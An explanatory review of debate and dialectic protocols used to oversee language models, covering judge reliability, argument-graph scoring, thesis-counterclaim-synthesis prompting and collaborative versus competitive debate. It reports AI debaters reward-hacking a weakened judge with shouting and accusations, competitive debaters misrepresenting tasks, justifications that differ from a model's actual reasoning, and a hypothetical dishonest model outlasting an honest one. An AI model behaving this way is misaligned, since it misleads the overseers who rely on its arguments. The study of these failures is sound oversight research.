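Henselmans and colleagues applied the protocol to nine models and 200 dilemmas. The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed on at least one criterion. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because only 18.2% of the scored defences failed, and two judges who each failed that share at random would agree about 70% of the time. Most of the failures came from two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, and the judges disagreed on roughly 30% of those two models' defences. For Llama 3.3, formatting errors explain part of the disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was judging its own defences, but GPT-5.4 found them insufficient overall at about the same rate, so the low scores don't seem to come from self-judging.

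Fewer than 0.5% of any model's defences failed on relevance, so that criterion hardly distinguished one defence from another. Most failures were on sufficiency. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but used more words such as "might" and "perhaps". Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't separate models that narrowed a claim for a good reason from those that did so to evade the question. Using such scores as rewards in debate training might therefore teach debaters to sound certain when they should not be.

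The judge can check whether an answer addresses its question and whether it contradicts an earlier one. All 144 defences in which a model contradicted or abandoned its original argument also failed on overall sufficiency. But the same judge scored every criterion in a defence, so its general impression may have influenced all the scores (a halo effect). The scenario supplies the facts in these dilemmas, whereas in a debate about real events the judge would also have to decide whether to believe the answers.

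The judge also has to trust that the argument it reads is the one that led to the verdict. The justification used a different scheme from the earlier reasoning on 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. The reasoning was also slightly easier to defend than the justification, although the experimenters gave models defending their reasoning an extra copy of it, which may have helped. A debate judge normally sees only what the debaters choose to present, so its critical questions may test an argument that had little effect on the model's decision.

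### Arguments as a graph of numbers

The most formal method calculates a verdict from the arguments. A model or a person first breaks the debate into separate arguments and draws them as points on a graph, where each link is an attack or a support. Every argument starts with a strength between 0 and 1. A formula then adjusts that strength according to the attacks on the argument and the support for it.

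One such formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", which Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, set out and extend to more general graphs. If the attacks on a claim are at least as strong as the support, the claim's new strength is:

starting strength − starting strength × (attack − support)

If the support is stronger, the new strength is:

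starting strength + (1 − starting strength) × (support − attack)

Suppose a claim starts with a neutral strength of 0.5, and one argument attacks it with strength 0.6 while another supports it with strength 0.4. The attack is stronger by 0.2, so the claim loses that fraction of its starting strength and ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

A rebuttal can reverse this outcome. If the claim's defender rebuts the attack with an argument of strength 0.5, the attack falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It is now weaker than the support, so the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. An objection therefore keeps its full strength unless someone rebuts it.

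When several arguments attack the same claim, the formula combines them before comparing them with the support. Two attacks of strengths *a* and *b* have a joint strength of *a* + *b* − *ab*. In the first example, a second attack of 0.6 would raise the joint strength from 0.6 to 0.84 and lower the claim to 0.28. The order of the attacks doesn't affect this calculation. However, a second attack that only rewords the first lowers the claim as much as a new argument of the same strength would, unless whoever draws the graph notices the repetition.

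*Contestable Multi-Agent Debate with Arena-based Argumentative Computation for Multimedia Verification* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses argument graphs to check online images and videos. The system divides each case into six claims about what the item shows, where and when someone recorded it, who is involved, why someone posted it, and whether it is authentic. It then searches for evidence on each claim and turns every piece into a card that states the argument, its source, whether it supports or attacks the claim, why it matters, and how strong it is. The strength combines the source's reliability, agreement with other sources, agreement between picture and text, and relevance.

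Each claim has its own small graph and starts with a score of 0.5. If a supporting and an attacking argument have nearly equal strengths, the system can have a judge model compare them and then adjust their strengths to match the outcome. If the final score is between 0.45 and 0.55, the system treats the claim as uncertain and refers it to a stronger model or a person.

This system uses a different formula from DF-QuAD and can reach a different verdict. It subtracts the total attack from the total support, then squares the result in a way that shrinks small differences. With a starting strength of 0.5, an attack of 0.6 and a support of 0.4, it gives about 0.48, so the system would label the claim uncertain. DF-QuAD gives 0.4, which would fall outside the uncertain range and count against the claim. Neither number is a probability that the claim is true, and finding out which formula is better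 would take tests on claims whose truth is already known.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the method with a video said to show an Indian Rafale fighter jet involved in Operation Sindoor, India's military operation against targets in Pakistan in May 2025. The video's caption supported the claim about the aircraft, but two other arguments attacked it. The final score was 0.18, and the system reported the claim as refuted. This is a single demonstration without accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how often the method is right.

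A graph lets a person inspect and change each step. Users of this system can follow a card to the article or video frame behind it, which a blind judge can't do. They can accept, reject or edit an argument or add a missing one, and the system recalculates the score. They can also see which argument changed the score and by how much. But a model judges the initial strengths, which evidence to include and whether it supports or attacks the claim, so the score can be wrong even when the calculation is correct.

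### Questions without an agreed answer

Debate-to-Detect doesn't allow ties, whereas the graph system can report uncertainty. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out whether model judges would declare a tie if they could. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, they collected questions on which people disagree or the answer is unknown, including moral dilemmas, political controversies, matters of taste and scientific puzzles such as whether parallel universes exist.

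Radharapu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first asked each model the questions directly, with "debatable" or a similar neutral answer as an option. They then had the model compare two short answers, one for each side, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Finally, two copies of the model debated the question for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

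On the unsolved scientific questions, GPT-4o gave a neutral answer 80% of the time when asked directly, but declared a tie in only 2% of its comparisons between written answers and 27% of the debates. Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral 92% of the time when asked directly, but declared no ties in the comparisons and ties in only 7% of the debates. Most results followed this pattern, but on questions about which of two explanations better fits a short story, Llama 3.1 8B was neutral 10% of the time when asked directly and declared a tie in 59% of the debates.

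A judge can reasonably choose a winner even when the question itself is open. The instructions for comparing written answers asked about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and one answer can be better on those grounds. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges considered the quality of the reasoning and presentation, but also had regular leanings, such as tending to answer "no" when scientific results are mixed, as they are on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections.

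They conclude that judges keep to their initial stance regardless of which models are debating. Their main evidence is that each judge's share of ties stayed about the same with different models as debaters. This doesn't fully support the conclusion, because the share of ties could stay constant while individual verdicts changed. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so current judges may behave differently.

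A judge's scoring method also affects how often it appears neutral. When the models scored each written answer separately on a scale from 0 to 10, they gave equal scores much more often than they declared ties in direct comparisons. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which never declared a tie on the unsolved scientific questions, gave both sides the same score 36% of the time. The equal scores may not reflect greater caution, because the models gave high scores to most answers, and many pairs would have matched even if the judge slightly preferred one side.

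In an early trial without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o usually picked a side even when asked directly. A protocol for open questions should therefore at least tell the judge that it may declare a tie. Many judges will still choose a winner, as the low numbers of ties show.

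## How do thesis, counterclaim and synthesis stages work?

A dialectic protocol has three stages. The thesis gives a first answer and the reasons for it, the counterclaim argues against the thesis, and the synthesis states which points from both hold up. The final answer comes from the synthesis, so nobody has to pick a winner. This is meant to keep what was right in each argument, whereas a judge who chooses one side discards the other even if part of it was right.

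In the simplest version, a single language model writes all three stages.

| Stage | What the model receives | What it must write | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | The question | An answer with reasons | The thesis goes to the counterclaim stage |
| Counterclaim | The question and the thesis | A defect in the thesis, and an opposing answer that corrects it | Both arguments go to the synthesis stage |
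| Synthesis | The question and both arguments | What the two agree on, what is wrong with each, and a third answer | The third answer is final, or becomes the thesis of a new cycle |

In ordinary self-criticism, a model that reconsiders a confident answer tends to repeat it, which Abdali, Solodko and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflecting Large Language Models*, call degeneracy of thought. The counterclaim stage addresses this by making the model write an opposing answer, so it has to consider an alternative. But the model must then also object to correct answers, and the protocol relies on the synthesis to reject those objections.

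### Where the three stages come from

*Hegel's Dialectics* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the three-part vocabulary of thesis, antithesis and synthesis to Johann Gottlieb Fichte, although popular accounts credit the pattern to the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Immanuel Kant had argued that reason, left to itself, reaches contradictory conclusions, a thesis and an antithesis, such as that the world has a beginning and that it has none. Fichte added a third step, in which a new concept unites the two sides. Hegel never used the three-part vocabulary to describe his own philosophy, and he complained that philosophers inspired by Kant had reduced the three-part form to "a lifeless schema" and imposed it on their subjects from outside.

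Hegel's method fits the triad poorly. The usual textbook example is the opening of his logic, where the concept of pure being has so little content that it turns into nothing, and becoming unites the two. Many later stages don't follow this pattern. The philosopher W. T. Stace, who favored the three-part reading, conceded that some of Hegel's "triads" have four terms and that one section has only two. Hegel also thought that each concept breaks down because of its own one-sidedness, so the opposition comes from within the concept rather than from an outside critic.

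Fichte's account of synthesis is the most useful idea for a protocol. He held that a synthesis limits the opposing sides rather than cancelling them, by showing in what respect and to what degree each is true. It can't simply assert both sides. Karl Popper objected to Hegel that any claim follows logically from a contradiction, so a person who accepts contradictions has no grounds for rejecting anything.

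### The cycle as a formula

Abdali and colleagues wrote the cycle as a formula and tested a version of it on language models. One of them, Julie Maybee, is the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry on Hegel. They treat a thesis *T* as a set of claims that don't contradict one another. An operator *A*, meaning a rule that turns one such set into another, produces the opposition *A*(*T*), which must deny at least one thing that *T* implies. A second operator, *S*, merges the two:

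next thesis = *S*(*T*, *A*(*T*))

The synthesis must be consistent, keep every claim that the thesis and the opposition share, and contain something missing from each.

Under the second condition, the synthesis has to keep any false premise that the thesis and the opposition both rely on. Under the third, it can't return the thesis unchanged, even when the thesis was entirely right, but it can keep the thesis's answer and add, for example, an explanation of why the objection fails. Abdali and colleagues also claim that the common ground never shrinks from one cycle to the next, but this doesn't follow from their conditions, because the next opposition may deny something that the previous two sides accepted.

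In the experiments, *A* and *S* are prompts, and no program checks whether the model's text meets the conditions. For questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics problems, the model receives two opposing solutions at the synthesis stage. It lists where they agree and the flaws in each, then writes a third solution that unifies them. The cycle runs at most three times.

When the aim is to produce a new idea, three other models vote after each synthesis on whether it followed the instructions for unifying the two views and whether it adds anything new to the previous thesis. The process stops when either vote fails, or after five cycles.

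Abdali and colleagues compared the dialectic prompts with several others. Of these, self-refine usually did best. It has a model criticize and revise its own answer without having to write an opposing one. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, GSM-Symbolic varies their names and numbers, and GSM-Hard uses larger numbers. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions in many subjects. In each cell, the first figure is for self-refine and the second is for the dialectic prompts.

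| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.4 → 95.5 | 85.2 → 88.4 | 65.5 → 64.6 | 74.9 → 74.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.3 → 94.0 | 70.9 → 77.0 | 57.4 → 57.4 | 62.7 → 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89.8 → 90.7 | 58.7 → 62.3 | 51.5 → 54.8 | 46.9 → 49.9 |
| Phi-4 | 95.0 → 95.4 | 83.9 → 84.9 | 62.9 → 63.5 | 71.1 → 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.3 → 93.3 | 77.4 → 78.4 | 58.5 → 65.8 | 60.1 → 61.3 |

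The dialectic prompts did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons, equally well in three and worse in two. The margins are often small, and the results are slightly biased in the method's favour because Abdali and colleagues tested it with the randomness of the model's wording either constant or falling from cycle to cycle, then reported whichever setting did better on each test. Neither setting was consistently better.

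These results suggest that writing a counterclaim improves on plain self-revision. They don't show how much the synthesis contributes, because every version of the experiment included it. They also don't show how many correct first answers became wrong in the later stages, because the scores cover only final answers.

Abdali and colleagues present sample runs for new ideas, since these can't be checked against an answer key. One run begins with the thesis that energy is continuous. The counterclaim is that electrons in atoms have discrete energy levels, and the synthesis is that energy is continuous in classical settings and quantized, or limited to separate values, in quantum ones. This conclusion combines parts of both sides but separates the two settings too sharply, since a free particle can have any energy even in quantum mechanics. Four more cycles add little beyond calls for clearer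 definitions and a closer look at the limits of quantum field theory.

In another run, about different sizes of infinity, the fourth synthesis ruled out physical measures such as time, but the fifth allowed insights from them again. The panel still approved the final idea as valid and new. Abdali and colleagues use "valid" to mean only that the model followed the procedure, and they leave the question of scientific truth to experts.

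### Evidence from outside the model

In those experiments, a single model wrote both arguments and then reconciled them, with nothing else to consult. Abbasloo (2025), in *Are Language Models Up to Sequential Optimization Problems?*, gave the model results from outside. The task was to find the highest point in a hidden landscape with a limited number of measurements. Abbasloo's system, ACE (short for "Act, Critique, Evolve"), has three roles:

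1. The actor proposes a search strategy and writes code for it, which is the thesis. A program runs the code and returns the measured heights.
2. The critic receives the strategy and the measurements, and lists problems and suggestions.
3. The synthesizer receives the measurements and the criticism, and writes a better strategy. It is the actor from the previous step, so it already has the thesis. The new strategy becomes the next thesis.

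With GPT-4-32K, an early version of GPT-4, ACE came within 5% of the maximum height in 88 of 100 runs. The same model succeeded in 36% of runs on its own, 38% with a majority vote among three copies, and 39% in a consensus debate between two copies. ACE succeeded in only 29% of runs with Llama-3-70B and 22% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. On a harder landscape, no method succeeded in more than 9% of runs with any model.

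Abbasloo then tried a version without outside feedback on multiple-choice questions. ACE scored 88.4% on a random selection, against 87.3% for the best alternative, and 85.0% on college physics, against 81.1%. On high-school statistics it scored 78.1%, below both the majority vote (80.7%) and the single model (79.6%). Abbasloo attributes the smaller benefit to the missing feedback. This is plausible, because without a measurement that can show a strategy failed, the synthesizer has only two arguments from the same model. But the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

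### Dialectic retrieval-augmented generation

Documents are another kind of outside evidence, but they can contradict each other. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations*, designed a dialectic version for Wikipedia passages in several languages. The model receives the question and the five most relevant passages, and writes a single reply in four labelled parts:

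1. **Extraction.** The model identifies the main points in the passages and those most relevant to the question. It may use only the passages, and it writes in English whatever their language.
2. **Explanation.** It discusses whether each passage is relevant, quotes the exact words and gives the passage's number. The prompt suggests a form of words that contrasts what one document claims with what another claims.
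3. **Dialectic argumentation.** It checks the second part, then combines the points into one explanation from a neutral perspective.
4. **Answer.** It gives a short answer in the language of the question.

The third part is the synthesis. No stage writes a thesis or a counterclaim, so the opposing claims have to come from the passages the search finds. If those passages all support one side, the synthesis has no opposing claims to reconcile.

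Ranaldi and colleagues tested the prompt on three collections of factual questions: MKQA, MLQA and XOR-TyDi QA. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 37% to 47% of the questions correctly, depending on the collection. The table compares dialectic RAG with plain RAG, in which the model receives the same passages and an instruction to answer from them.

| Accuracy (%), plain → dialectic RAG | MKQA | MLQA | XOR-TyDi QA |
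|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.4 → 68.2 | 58.6 → 65.5 | 51.2 → 60.7 |
| Llama3-70B | 60.1 → 67.3 | 56.6 → 62.4 | 49.2 → 55.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 57.3 → 56.7 | 54.5 → 53.5 | 48.1 → 48.1 |
| Llama3-1B | 50.6 → 48.6 | 48.6 → 48.0 | 41.7 → 38.3 |

Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for the two larger models, but stayed the same or fell for the smaller ones. The smaller models often failed to follow the procedure. GPT-4o followed all the instructions in 90.5% of its replies, compared with 58.4% for Llama3-8B and 40.0% for Llama3-1B.

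Training the small models on dialectic replies raised their scores. Ranaldi and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 6,300 of these replies, discarded those that gave a wrong final answer or didn't follow the instructions, and trained the models on about 3,000 of the rest. Llama3-8B then scored 63.6%, 59.3% and 52.7% on the three collections, compared with 60.3%, 56.3% and 48.5% when trained on ordinary RAG replies.

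When they removed one part at a time on MKQA, accuracy for the two larger models fell by an average of 5.2% without the explanation and 6.5% without the dialectic argumentation. This is better evidence for a synthesis stage than Abdali and colleagues provide, but some of the gain over plain RAG may come from writing out any reasoning at all. The plain RAG prompt doesn't have the model reason before answering, and many of the questions involve no real conflict, such as who wrote a set of variations on a nursery tune. The scoring was also lenient. A reply counted as correct if it contained the expected answer, so one that named two candidates could have passed.

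In a smaller test, Ranaldi and colleagues took 20 questions about disputed territories from the BORDERLINES dataset and put each to the models in English and in the languages of both claimants. The expected answer was the country that controls the territory. In English, GPT-4o gave that answer to 85% of the questions with plain RAG and to all of them with dialectic RAG. When the researchers counted a question only if the answers in all three languages matched the expected one, the figures were 81.6% and 100%. The improvement in English amounts to three more correct answers out of 20.

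### A question with two conflicting documents

One of those questions is whether the Sixty-Four Villages East of the River, an area on the north bank of the Amur, is a territory of Russia or of the Republic of China. Two of the passages the search found support different answers.

According to the Russian passage, an 1858 treaty ceded the land north of the Amur to Russia but let the Manchu residents stay. Russian troops drove them out in 1900, and most of the area now belongs to two districts of Russia's Amur region. The Chinese passage quotes a later treaty that barred Russia from occupying land where Chinese people lived. It describes the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 as Russia's excuse for sending in troops.

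With plain RAG, GPT-4o answered "Russia" in English and Russian but "Republic of China" in Chinese. If that Chinese answer serves as the thesis, and these two passages are the only evidence, the three stages could run as follows:

1. **Thesis.** The model receives the question and both passages. It answers "the Republic of China", because the later treaty barred Russia from land where Chinese people lived, they did live in these villages, and Russia took the villages by force.
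2. **Counterclaim.** The model receives the same material along with the thesis, and looks for a defect. It objects that the thesis explains who was wronged in 1900, which doesn't settle whose territory the villages are now. The treaty of 1858 had already ceded the land, and the residents' right to stay was a right to live on Russian territory. Russia also governs the area today. The opposing answer is "Russia".
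3. **Synthesis.** The model receives the question, the passages and both arguments. It notes that both sides accept that the residents had treaty rights and that Russian troops drove them out. From the thesis, it keeps the claim that the expulsion violated those rights. It rejects the step from that violation to the conclusion that the villages are Chinese territory today. From the counterclaim, it keeps the fact of present Russian control. It answers "Russia".

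GPT-4o's reply to the dialectic prompt was similar. It described the villages as historically Chinese, explained that they came under Russian control after 1900, and gave "Russia" as the answer in all three languages.

The synthesis separates two meanings of "territory of", legal entitlement and actual control, but it can't establish which one is meant in the question. The expected answer is "Russia" because the dataset uses actual control as its criterion, which the prompt doesn't mention. Someone who read the question as being about legal entitlement could accept every fact in the synthesis and still dispute its answer.

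The same two arguments could also have produced a poor synthesis. "The villages are Chinese by right and Russian in practice" is a defensible summary, but it doesn't choose between the options. "The two countries share the villages" would be false.

### When a synthesis compromises with error

Fichte's idea of limiting each side works when both claims are true in different respects. Energy can be continuous in one setting and quantized in another, and one party can have the legal claim to a territory while another rules it. The synthesis is then more accurate than either claim alone.

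Synthesis usually doesn't work for a yes-or-no question. If two answers contradict each other in the same respect, at most one is true, and any position between them gives up part of the true answer. For example, if the thesis is that a sum equals 12, the counterclaim is that it equals 15, and 12 is correct, then a synthesis of 13.5 is wrong. It would also be wrong to conclude that the answer depends on the method.

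The prompts that Abdali and colleagues used encourage this mistake. The model must write the counterclaim as someone who has already noticed a defect in the thesis. The form for the mathematics synthesis then has spaces for defects in both solutions, so a model that fills in every space will find fault even with a correct one.

How much this matters depends on how often the thesis was right to begin with. Let *p* be the share of theses that are correct, *r* the share of wrong ones that the synthesis repairs, and *s* the share of correct ones that it spoils. The final accuracy is:

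*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

The synthesis improves on the thesis only if (1 − *p*)*r* is larger than *ps*, where *p* is the share of theses that are correct, *r* is the share of wrong theses the synthesis corrects, and *s* is the share of correct theses it spoils. If it corrects 40% of wrong theses and 60% of theses are correct, it can spoil up to about 27% of the correct ones before the gain disappears. If 95% are correct, it can spoil only about 2%. Habitual compromise therefore lowers accuracy most when the model already answers well.

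An instruction might prevent this by requiring the model to decide first whether both answers can be true. If they can't, the model would have to name the wrong one, explain the error, and keep the other unchanged. It would then have to give one of the permitted answers or state that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

Abdali and colleagues already include parts of this instruction in their prompt for generating ideas. The model can either qualify contradictory statements or reject them, and it must list any it rejects and explain why. The mathematics prompt has no such option, so their accuracy scores don't test it. They leave experiments on how decisive the synthesis should be to future work.

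Ranaldi and colleagues have the model finish with a short answer, which on an either-or question pushes it to choose. The model may still choose the wrong option if its neutral explanation gave a false claim too much credit. They tested removing whole parts of the prompt but did not compare a neutral synthesis with one that could reject a side outright.

To test the effect of demanding a unified view, experimenters could give the same pairs of arguments to two versions of the synthesis prompt, one that demands such a view and one that allows the model to reject a side. Some questions would have one wholly correct side, and others would have part of the truth on each. The experimenters would count wrong answers that synthesis corrected separately from right answers that it made wrong. A model allowed to reject a side might discard a position that was half right. On a yes-or-no question, a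 synthesizer that can reject a side does the same job as a judge, except that it may have written both arguments itself.

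## How do these stages compare with a debate that one side wins?

In an argumentative debate, each side defends one answer to the end, and the judge picks a winner. A dialectic protocol differs in four ways that matter to anyone relying on the result.

| | Argumentative debate | Dialectic protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters' goal | Persuade the judge | Complete each stage as instructed |
| Conceding a point | Often forbidden | Expected in the synthesis |
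| Final output | One of the two answers, often with a confidence score | An answer, with an account of what survives from each side |
| What a reader can check | Both full cases and the verdict | Which points the synthesis kept or rejected, and why |

### Goals and concessions

The rules in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments are clearly competitive. Debaters were instructed to treat winning as "the primary objective" and to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logical reasoning, and they were forbidden to concede.

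These instructions came with no actual reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes debates used in training, where a judge model's verdicts replace human ratings. One debater, Alice, gives an answer, Bob responds, and in some runs Alice adds a rebuttal. When the experimenters weakened the judge, Alice's rebuttals filled up with bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. The rebuttal still helped, since training with it under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training without it under the standard judge.

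A model that writes a counterclaim in a dialectic protocol does not have to persuade a judge, so it has less incentive to exaggerate. But it also has no incentive to find a real error, and a weak objection satisfies its instructions as well as a strong one.

When debaters are forbidden to concede, the judge always hears a full case for each answer. But a debater who has run out of good replies must keep arguing, and the judge has to notice this without help. A concession would be a useful signal, as long as the debater conceded because of the argument.

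Speaking order can affect whether a model changes its answer in a debate. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. They told the models to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and not to change it merely to agree. When two models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in 3.1% of its debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two models revised theirs in 28% to 41% of debates. When the models answered in turn, however, GPT-4.1 readily followed the verdicts it had just read. These disputes have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show which revisions were improvements. But if speaking order has this much influence on whether a model changes its verdict, its concession is weak evidence that the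 other side was right.

### Verdicts and what a reader can check

If both debaters are wrong, a judge who must pick a winner will be wrong too. A synthesis can give a third answer, though it can also introduce a mistake that neither side made.

The synthesis may also have to recommend an action. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) applies the three stages to AI agents that have failed at a task. The synthesis must state the cause of the failure and whether to search again, revise the answer or confirm it. A reader can then check the stated cause against the evidence and see whether the action follows from that cause.

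After an argumentative debate, the reader has both cases but may not know which points decided the verdict, because a judge can choose a winner without explaining why. A synthesis should list the accepted points. If the protocol saves the thesis and the counterclaim, the reader can then trace each point to its source and look for omissions.

This kind of checking won't expose a false premise that both arguments share. The explanation may also leave out what led to the answer, as happened with some of the justifications that Henselmans and colleagues examined.

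### The case for each

Competition gives debaters a reason to look for errors, as Irving and colleagues argued in 2018. Suppose two models disagree about why a website crashed, and one blames a software update and quotes a made-up line from the error log. The other model has a strong reason to check the log if it will lose when the judge believes the quotation. If it were looking for common ground instead, it might accept the line and build on it.

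Synthesis is more useful than picking a winner when both sides are partly right. Suppose one model blames the update, the other blames a shortage of memory, and the update caused the program to use up its memory. A judge who picks one answer leaves out half the explanation, and each debater has a reason to deny the other's half. A synthesis can include both causes and show how they are connected.

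A supervisor who suspects deception will therefore care most about competition. In the LessWrong discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, one commenter made this objection to a collaborative form of debate, saying that it sounded like "a scaffolded grader" and arguing that research on oversight needs to test the adversarial setting.

### Dialectic judging of a two-sided debate

The two approaches can be combined. According to the abstract of *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026), two expert models evaluate and defend competing answers, and each argues only for an answer it believes. A third model, acting as a blind judge, uses dialectic argumentation to decide the winner.

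This is a hybrid because the reasoning is dialectic but it still produces a winner. The experts defend their own answers, as in Adhikari and Lapata's experiment with blind judges, so a sincere mistake can mislead the judge. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that models were more persuasive when they defended their own stance, which would help a mistaken expert as well as a correct one.

Ranaldi and Ranaldi tested the system on six tasks, with multilingual and multimodal questions. According to the abstract, dialectic argumentation consistently did better than single-expert baselines, and fine-tuning the experts on a weaker model's dialectic judgments improved their reasoning without supervision.

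The abstract gives no accuracy figures and mentions no comparison with an ordinary debate judge. Without that comparison, the improvement could come from the second expert, from the debate between the experts, or from the way the judge reasons. To separate these explanations, experimenters could give the same transcripts to two copies of the judge, one told to pick a winner and the other told to work through a dialectic argument first. Both copies would need the same amount of space for reasoning, since a judge that writes more before deciding may do better whatever it writes. Until someone reports such a test, the best evidence comes from experiments that change the debaters' rules instead of the judge's.

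### Letting debaters change their answers

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues compared a debate without concessions to disagreement resolution, a protocol in which either model may adopt the other's answer. In each turn, both models read the latest arguments and identify the crux, which is the premise, step or sub-question they disagree on. Each model then keeps or switches its answer and writes a new argument. The exchange stops when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

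The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models had started with the correct answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives averages over both judges and three collections of questions.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate without concessions | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
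| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

In the competitive debates, judges did no better than the 50% they would have scored by tossing a coin between the two models' answers. They were more accurate in double consultancy, which has no rebuttals.

Disagreement resolution did much better overall, but the gain came mainly from one pair of models. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it scored below double consultancy. Always trusting the stronger model's first answer would also have beaten it overall, and a supervisor might know from past results which model was stronger. However, its advantage over debate doesn't depend on one model being stronger. When Jiang and colleagues selected questions so that each model was right about half the time, disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11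 of 12 settings.

The judge contributed little to these results. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the two models ended in agreement on 607 of 619 questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer on 605 of them. The accuracy figures for disagreement resolution therefore mostly measure how often the model with the right answer convinced the other.

The opposite happened on some questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. GPT-4o-mini was right only 38.6% of the time after GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had discussed them. In every discussion, one of the two models started with the right answer, but well over half of the discussions ended with both supporting a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

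The models' stated confidence was of little use for detecting these traps. Jiang and colleagues converted "high", "medium" and "low" confidence to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, then averaged the squared distance from 1 for right answers and from 0 for wrong ones. The scores were 0.07 to 0.14 for right answers and 0.41 to 0.55 for wrong ones. A model that always reported high confidence would score about 0.06 and 0.56, so these models were often nearly as confident in their mistakes as in their right answers.

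The benefit also depended on having a weak judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the debaters, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn something from the conflict itself.

They assume that both models follow instructions and generally reason reliably. They expect a dishonest model to defeat either protocol, but they didn't test one. Disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable, because a dishonest model could hold to its answer until the honest one gave way. The judge would then see two models in agreement, whereas a debate without concessions would end with the honest model still objecting.

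### Changing what debaters are trying to do

Jiang and colleagues let the debaters concede and also changed their goal. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared competitive debaters, who try to win over the judge, with debaters who try to reach consensus. They also designed collaborative debaters, who cooperate by supplying missing evidence and accepting each other's correct points but need not agree. In this version, a judge still makes the final decision.

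The main task was to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. Some responses were mathematics problems that had to meet a list of requirements, while others checked a claim against evidence or decided whether a question was answerable. The judge was the same model as the first debater, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when a weaker judge supervises stronger debaters.

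The table shows F2 scores averaged over ten runs. F2 combines the share of mistakes that the judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to catching mistakes.

| Debaters (first model also judges) | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
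| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate made the judge miss many more mistakes. One debater always had to argue that the response was fine, and the judge believed that debater too often. Chen and colleagues found that competitive debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, while consensus-seeking debaters tended to repeat each other. When an independent rater checked claims on the disputed responses, competitive debates had the largest share contradicted by the evidence, and collaborative debates had the largest share supported by it.

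The collaborative debates improved only slightly on using the better model alone, and with GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small they did worse. Adding a weak partner can still reduce a stronger model's performance, even when the two are not competing.

F2 also penalizes false alarms only lightly. If 60% of responses contained mistakes, a judge that flagged every response would score about 88. However, Chen and colleagues also reported F1, which weights missed mistakes and false alarms equally, for a single run with six pairs of models. By that measure, collaborative debate beat competitive debate for all six pairs.

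Besides having a different goal, collaborative debate took place only when the two models initially disagreed, whereas competitive debate covered every response. Limiting competitive debate to initial disagreements raised its scores, but they stayed below the collaborative ones. The collaborative rules also required debaters to look for weaknesses in their own claims and help the judge weigh their confidence, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

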